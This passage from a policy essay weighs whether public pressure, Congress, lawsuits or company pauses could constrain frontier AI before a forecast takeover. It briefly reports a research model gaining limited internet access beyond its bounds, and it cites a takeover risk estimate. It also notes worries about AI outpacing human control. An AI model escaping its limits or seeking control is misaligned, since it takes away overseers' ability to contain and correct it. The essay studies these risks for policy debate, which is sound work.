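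The American and Chinese official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, also mentions only a dialogue and a channel. Neither government promised to limit what its companies build.

The announcement came nine weeks after the disclosure, but the break-in did not cause the talks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that officials had begun discussing an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, because Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments. In that article, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, recalls that he urged Trump's team to continue an earlier dialogue but found them uninterested. He said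 this had "all changed in the past few weeks". On the day OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the two countries already planned to meet.

The break-in may have influenced what they discussed. On 4 September Laurie Chen of Reuters reported that the United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. Concern about Mythos could also be the reason, since its hacking abilities had worried officials in the spring.

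Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In a Cold War precedent, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, but both kept adding to their nuclear arsenals. A hotline can keep an accident from becoming a war, but it does not make the technology safer.

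### Public pressure, expert alarm or security

Polls suggest that the break-in did not greatly change what the public wanted. In Rasmussen's polls, support for AI regulation among likely voters was about the same in September as in March, and only 1% of voters in Cygnal's post-election poll said AI had driven their vote. Some people may have started to care more about AI without changing their answers, but these polls show little sign of the sharp rise in public concern that makes focusing events powerful.

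Experts were more alarmed. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the independent investigators called the break-in a "major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

Public pressure best explains what the attorneys general did. Most states elect them, and demanding answers from an unpopular industry probably would not lose them votes. Prosecutors from both parties acted, which suggests they expected voters in both parties to approve. But Bonta sued 13 days after the election, so he was not trying to win votes in it, and prosecutors would normally take an interest in a serious hack anyway.

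The European Commission's questions look more like a response to experts than to the public, because voters do not elect its officials and the questions were about technical matters such as security and outside evaluation. Security concerns best explain the talks with China. Public opinion was not an obstacle, since most Americans had already told pollsters that safety mattered more than staying ahead. Any influence the public had is hard to detect, because voters and security officials wanted compatible things.

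Congress did the least, although its members depend directly on voters. House members introduced a frontier safety bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but Congress passed no safety law before the election. News From The States reported on 28 September that the Senate was entering its last week before the midterms, so Congress had only about ten weeks to act, including the summer recess, rather than the 15 in the table. In 1962 it had needed a little over twelve weeks for the drug law, and that bill had already been through a Senate committee.

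A federal law also needs the agreement of far more people than a subpoena does. An attorney general can open an investigation alone, and the Commission could send questions under an existing law. The attorneys general could therefore have been the fastest to act even if the public had pushed equally hard on Congress and the Commission.

Even so, the break-in put much less pressure on Congress than thalidomide had. In 1962 newspapers printed photographs of children born without arms or legs, and parents could imagine it happening to their own. In 2026 the main victim was a technology company that few voters used and that had stopped the intrusion on its own.

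## Whether public pressure could change frontier AI development in time

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI models on human ratings, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and "meaningful risks" within six to 12 months (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). President Donald Trump, who has promoted rapid AI development, can veto federal laws for about 26 of those 36 months. If Christiano is right, voters who want stricter rules have very little time, though they will have several more elections if his estimate is a decade too early.

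### How much time there may be

Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and controlling what happens on Earth, with neither ordinary people nor Trump able to stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). On a podcast a week later, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He thought the chance of superintelligence arriving in that time was perhaps one in three if companies did not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but said he was speaking as a private citizen. His numbers are one expert's judgement, and there are no past takeovers to check them against.

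There is some evidence that AI progress has sped up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

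OpenAI's data also suggest an acceleration. The company published scores for 13 of its models that measure how badly each one predicts text from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the score fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Sceptics accept these numbers but explain them differently. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training, then fixed the problem and got two years of delayed improvements at once. That catch-up can happen only once, so progress should slow. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Both companies may have made the same advance, training models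 to reason, at different times. That would fit the lower figure METR found when it included other companies. But even if nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, and Congress has not sped up.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal trends and found that its model Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Automated research might or might not then lead quickly to superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that automation will come sooner but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

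Todd also scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to take short timelines seriously, but Todd scored measures like revenue and benchmark results, which are much easier to extrapolate than the arrival of superintelligence.

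### What Congress can do before 2029

The new Congress sits from 3 January 2027. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With 56 senators, they would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On Hashim's numbers, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to vote with them. They could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, but that would not help them override a veto. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) also describes Trump's veto as the main limit on new federal laws. He holds that power until 20 January 2029.

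Democrats will have some ways to bargain with Trump. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, lists investigations, spending negotiations and the power to block nominees. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a spending or defence bill that he wants, as Republicans tried to do with preemption in 2025.

The most favourable period for passing AI laws may last only about a year. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, written before the midterms, Anton Leicht advised people who want such laws to prepare for the months right after the election and finish before the presidential primaries, which start in early 2028.

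### Adding up the delay

The time from now until a law affects developers has four parts:

total delay = months until AI decides votes + months to reach the agenda + months to pass + months to take effect

The table applies this to three possible federal laws. A disclosure law would make developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A testing law would require independent tests and let the government stop the release of a model that failed. A pause would forbid companies to train more capable models for at least six months. The table counts months from December 2026, and every number of months in it is an assumption.

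| Assumed months | Disclosure | Testing | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until AI decides votes | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| To reach the agenda | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| To pass | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| To take effect | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 17 | 30 | 24 |
| In force | May 2028 | June 2029 | December 2028 |

Disclosure rules would not have to wait for public support to grow, because leading companies already accept them. The estimate for a pause includes 12 months for support to grow, because only 30% of adults wanted one in September 2026. The estimated time to pass a law is close to the nine months that California and New York took, but it is shorter for a pause because Congress would probably pass one only in an emergency. Testing would take the longest to start because the government would need to hire staff and agree on standards. Illinois allowed 18 months for its audits.

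The dates depend heavily on the assumptions. If Congress acts on testing without waiting for more pressure, and the four stages take 0, 2, 4 and 6 months, the law is in force by December 2027. If legislators wait for evidence from the November 2028 election that AI decides votes, the stages take 23, 3, 9 and 12 months and the law starts in November 2030, a year after Christiano's three-year period ends.

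### Multiplying the chances

A law that arrives in time also has to get through every stage and then make a difference:

chance of success = reaches a vote × passes × signed × in force in time × changes what developers do

Each chance is for a bill that has already passed the earlier stages. "In time" means by November 2029. A new president could sign bills starting in January 2029, but that would leave only ten months, so the calculation counts only laws from the 2027–28 Congress.

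A serious accident would raise most of these chances together, so each cell gives the chance without one, then the chance with one. By "serious" I mean that it visibly injures or kills people, which the Hugging Face break-in did not. All the figures above the products are assumptions.

| Assumed chance, without / with an accident | Disclosure | Testing | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches a vote in both chambers | 80% / 95% | 70% / 95% | 10% / 50% |
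| Passes both | 80% / 95% | 50% / 80% | 20% / 40% |
| The president signs | 65% / 90% | 50% / 80% | 30% / 50% |
| In force by November 2029 | 90% / 95% | 70% / 80% | 80% / 80% |
| Developers build or release models differently | 30% / 30% | 60% / 70% | 80% / 80% |
| Product | 11.2% / 23.1% | 7.4% / 34.0% | 0.4% / 6.4% |

If the chance of a serious accident early enough to matter is 20%, another assumption, the overall figure for testing is:

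0.2 × 34.0% + 0.8 × 7.4% = 13%

The same sum gives 14% for disclosure and about 2% for a pause.

Passing a law is much more likely than changing what developers do. Multiplying only the first three rows gives about a 50% chance that a disclosure law passes and a 26% chance that a testing law does. Without an accident, the chance for a disclosure law is 42%. This is close to the rate in Gilens and Page's data, where 43% of proposed federal changes with 80% public support happened within four years. The last step cuts the disclosure estimate by more than half, because the leading developers already publish safety plans. A disclosure law would mainly affect companies that publish as little as they can.

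The next table changes one thing at a time in the testing forecast.

| Change | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| A serious accident is twice as likely (40%) | 18% |
| The president is certain to sign | 20% |
| Testing is certain to change what developers do | 20% |
| The deadline is November 2027 | 2% |
| The deadline is the end of 2036 | About 60% |

The deadline matters far more than anything else. The 2% estimate is based on a signed law having a 5% chance of being in force by November 2027, or 15% after an accident. The 60% estimate is based on five Congresses in a row having the same chance of success, with no time limit on any of them. It is probably too high, since whatever stopped one Congress might also stop the next, although a president who favoured regulation would raise the odds. Two people who agree about everything in American politics could still reach opposite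 conclusions about whether voters can affect superintelligence if one expects it in 2027 and the other in 2037.

The last step matters most for disclosure, because doubling its probability to 60% would double the overall probability to 27%. Nearly all the chance of a pause comes from the possibility of an accident.

Hashim expects mandatory testing to pass in early 2027. Readers who agree could replace the no-accident figures for testing with 90%, 80%, 70%, 90% and 60%, which gives 27%. A pessimist might choose 40%, 30%, 20%, 50% and 40%, which gives 0.5%. Neither set is absurd, so the 13% is only a rough estimate.

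### Earlier forecasts of AI laws

Forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative finished with a 1% chance that the United States would pass a law substantively regulating AI before 2026, and it did not. Small markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, gave higher chances for 2026:

| Market | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, January 2026 | A new federal safety requirement for AI companies in 2026 | 37% |
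| *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, November 2025 | Congress overrides at least some state AI laws | 38% |
| *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, October 2025 | More liability for harm from AI | 23% |
| The same market | Limits on models above a certain size or amount of computing | 13% |

Very few people traded in these markets, so a single bet could move the price. The markets also cover the outgoing Congress. The 37% includes executive orders, which a president can issue without any votes in Congress. The 13% is the most relevant to frontier AI, but it predates the Hugging Face break-in and the Democrats' win. Both should raise the chance for the next Congress, though the president could still veto a bill.

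### Executive orders, lawsuits and subpoenas

A president can act much faster than Congress. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government, using a law meant for national defence. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. A president can therefore respond to voters within weeks by executive order, but the next president can revoke the order just as quickly. Trump could order mandatory testing himself, though a national security scare seems more likely than a poll to persuade him.

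Lawsuits don't need his consent. California's case over the Hugging Face break-in may take years, but the risk of losing a similar case already gives other companies a reason to be more careful and gives their insurers and investors a reason to ask questions.

Bracy notes in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that committee chairs in the new Congress will also be able to demand documents. The president can't veto a subpoena. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. This could give legislators the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report. It wouldn't restrict any model, but showing members of Congress what the companies know could lead them to pass a law sooner.

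Public opinion clearly plays a part, since voters elect most state attorneys general and gave Democrats the majority that will put them in control of the committees. But few voters chose that majority because of frontier AI, so Democrats have gained powers over AI with little indication of how voters want them used.

### What companies did before any law required it

OpenAI has twice paused work without a law requiring it. Axios reported that on 18 August 2026, four weeks after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, when the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

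Security failures are the simplest explanation for both pauses. The September pause began with an incident inside the company, and support for AI regulation had hardly changed since March. Politics may still have influenced OpenAI, because state attorneys general were already investigating it and another escape would have hurt the company. Public opinion probably influenced it mostly through those officials. The pauses also show that a company can stop more easily than a government can, and that it can soon start again.

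Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a more lasting arrangement in which each company would adopt "common limits" on its models' capabilities and promise not to cross one until it had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would partly depend on pretraining loss, the measure of text prediction that OpenAI published. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and saying he was eager to collaborate.

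Kaplan also acknowledged that a company could stay below the limit and still make its models much more capable, because pretraining loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, which is where it learns to write code and solve science problems. Each company would also be making its own promise, so nobody could force it to stop if a competitor went ahead. Kaplan says he wants limits because of uncertainty about whether AI systems will do what people intend. Voters also want slower development, but that does not mean he was responding to them.

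### The share sell-off after the midterms

Investors reacted to the election within two days. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index full of technology companies, fell 5.5%, and the companies in the narrower Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion in value, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 9%. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) reported that share prices had risen the day before, when investors were relieved that the results were clear.

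The main fear was that Democrats would delay data centres. The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the capacity due in 2028, and Hashim reported that Goldman Sachs had warned short-term moratoria might affect 45% of planned expansion. Both figures count projects that might be delayed, so they are much higher than SemiAnalysis's pre-election estimate of the delay from existing local restrictions.

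The sell-off had other causes besides the election. The Nasdaq had fallen almost 12% since 6 October, so it had already lost about 7% before the sell-off began. Higher interest rates had made it harder for smaller data-centre companies to borrow, and investors were starting to doubt that spending on AI would pay off.

The effect did not last either. Shares recovered some of their losses the next day, when Trump defended the data-centre boom (Mollman, 2026, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*). By 11 November, Wall Street was nearly back to its level before the sell-off (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*). Eight days later, Anthropic went public in the largest share offering on record, the Associated Press reported.

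This is good evidence that investors thought voters could hurt the industry, and it is better evidence than the pauses are that public opinion had some effect. But investors care about profits. A fall in share prices makes it more expensive to build data centres, but it doesn't require a company to test a model. A company that needs to reassure its shareholders may even release products sooner.

### The case that industry and rivalry with China will prevail

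One reason to expect little from public pressure is that Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025 although most voters opposed overriding them. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that the order challenged the will of voters in states run by both parties. In the midterms that followed, only 1% of voters in Cygnal's poll chose a candidate because of AI, which gives Trump little reason to change his mind.

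Slow institutions make it harder for public pressure to change frontier AI development in time. In three years, state policy moves about 18% of the way towards a lasting change in opinion, while frontier AI may change radically. Regulators would also be writing tests for models that will be out of date when the rules take effect. Companies can influence those rules long after voters have stopped following the subject, and they will have the money to do it. Analysts told Fox Business that AI spending would probably stay strong in 2027 despite the election.

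Most Americans told pollsters that safe development mattered more than keeping the lead, but competition with China may keep national security officials from acting on that preference. If China built a decisive military advantage with AI, voters would blame the government that had slowed American companies down, even if those voters had asked for the slowdown. Chinese state media already present the election as bad for the American industry. Global Times' *US political divisions cloud AI industry outlook* (2026) quotes an analyst who thinks the parties' differences could affect long-term investment.

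How much international rivalry limits a government depends on what voters ask for. Rivalry is a strong argument against a pause by one country, a much weaker one against testing, and a very weak one against making companies publish safety plans. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of a rival country's, and both advance at the same speed. A six-month American pause would erase the lead. Tests that delayed each American release by one month would cut the lead in released models to five months, but it wouldn't shrink further if companies trained their next model during testing. Publishing a safety plan would barely affect the lead.

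Christiano thinks the companies' security is so poor that an adversary could steal their methods, so China may also gain any improvements to American algorithms. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix their security, which he says would take months, possibly six to 12. A president who cares more about China than about public opinion could accept that reasoning. But Christiano admits few people agree with him, and rival companies are unlikely to stop while they doubt the others will.

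### The case that AI will become a voting issue in time

Hashim believes the midterms have already broken the usual pattern. Democrats have large majorities, some mentioned AI in their victory speeches, and Republicans who have just lost badly with Trump may be more willing to vote against him. AI companies think a Democrat could be president in 2029, so they have reason to oppose regulation less fiercely now. Hashim thinks Trump, who hates losing, might then sign a law he would have rejected a year earlier.

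Some of this is already visible. The industry's political spending failed in several prominent races, and preemption proposals have become more generous to the states each time. Hashim writes that safety groups "won big", but candidates who benefited from Public First's money won only two of four competitive races. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits anxiety about AI and technology for the Democrats' victory, but Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests.

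The better argument is that AI could soon decide many more people's votes. If the share of people who vote on AI doubled every year, it would rise from 1% in November 2026 to 4% in November 2028. If half of those voters switched from one candidate to the other because of AI, as in the earlier example of a 100,000-voter district, the margin would move by four percentage points. That would decide many close races, and legislators would see the shift in polls well before the election.

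Nobody knows whether the salience of AI will double. It can rise even while support for regulation stays flat, as it has so far, because someone who has wanted stricter rules since 2025 may start voting on the issue only after losing a job. Faster AI progress would also bring faster job losses and more accidents, so public attention might grow faster too. This is the main reason to doubt forecasts based on past issues, such as those in Caughey and Warshaw's data, which typically did not change as quickly while legislators were debating them.

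Even then, many of the votes would come late. A president elected in November 2028 might be willing to sign a testing law, but under the earlier assumptions the law would not take effect until 2030. Public pressure helps much more if politicians change their positions in 2027 because they fear that election. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though they do not expect the patchwork of state laws to end.

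### Whether to address the public or officials

People who want safer AI disagree about where to spend their effort. Some, such as the protest group PauseAI, try to persuade the public. Others write draft laws, brief officials and work inside governments.

Persuading officials directly has brought quick action. In May 2023 hundreds of AI experts and executives signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That November, without much pressure from voters, Britain held an international summit on AI safety and set up the body that became its AI Security Institute. Officials can also discuss details that are too technical for a public campaign, such as who should pay an auditor. But the institute still needs companies' permission to test their models, which is roughly what one would expect when ministers have been persuaded of a danger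 and voters are not paying attention.

Supporters of public campaigning argue that costly rules need voters' support, because companies will always have more lobbyists. The data-centre ballots support this argument, as does the collapse of the moratorium on state laws once it became well known. Opponents reply that campaigners can't control what the public asks for, and that people worried about electricity bills may be satisfied with cheaper electricity. A popular movement could also make AI a partisan issue, which would be especially damaging before 2029, when even 56 Democratic senators would need at least four Republicans to pass a bill and 11 to override a veto.

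Whether public pressure could work in time depends on the rule. Officials can probably get disclosure rules passed by negotiating with companies. Mandatory testing needs both a well-written bill and enough public attention to stop companies from removing its important clauses, so a campaign with only one of these is likely to fail. A legally enforced pause has almost no chance without a large change in public opinion or an accident, and a campaign to persuade voters would take longer than Christiano thinks is left.

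He has suggested persuading a much smaller group, the employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. If everyone at both companies agreed on a pause, he said, it would be reasonably likely to happen. They could make that decision without Congress, but their competitors would still have to be persuaded or forced to follow.
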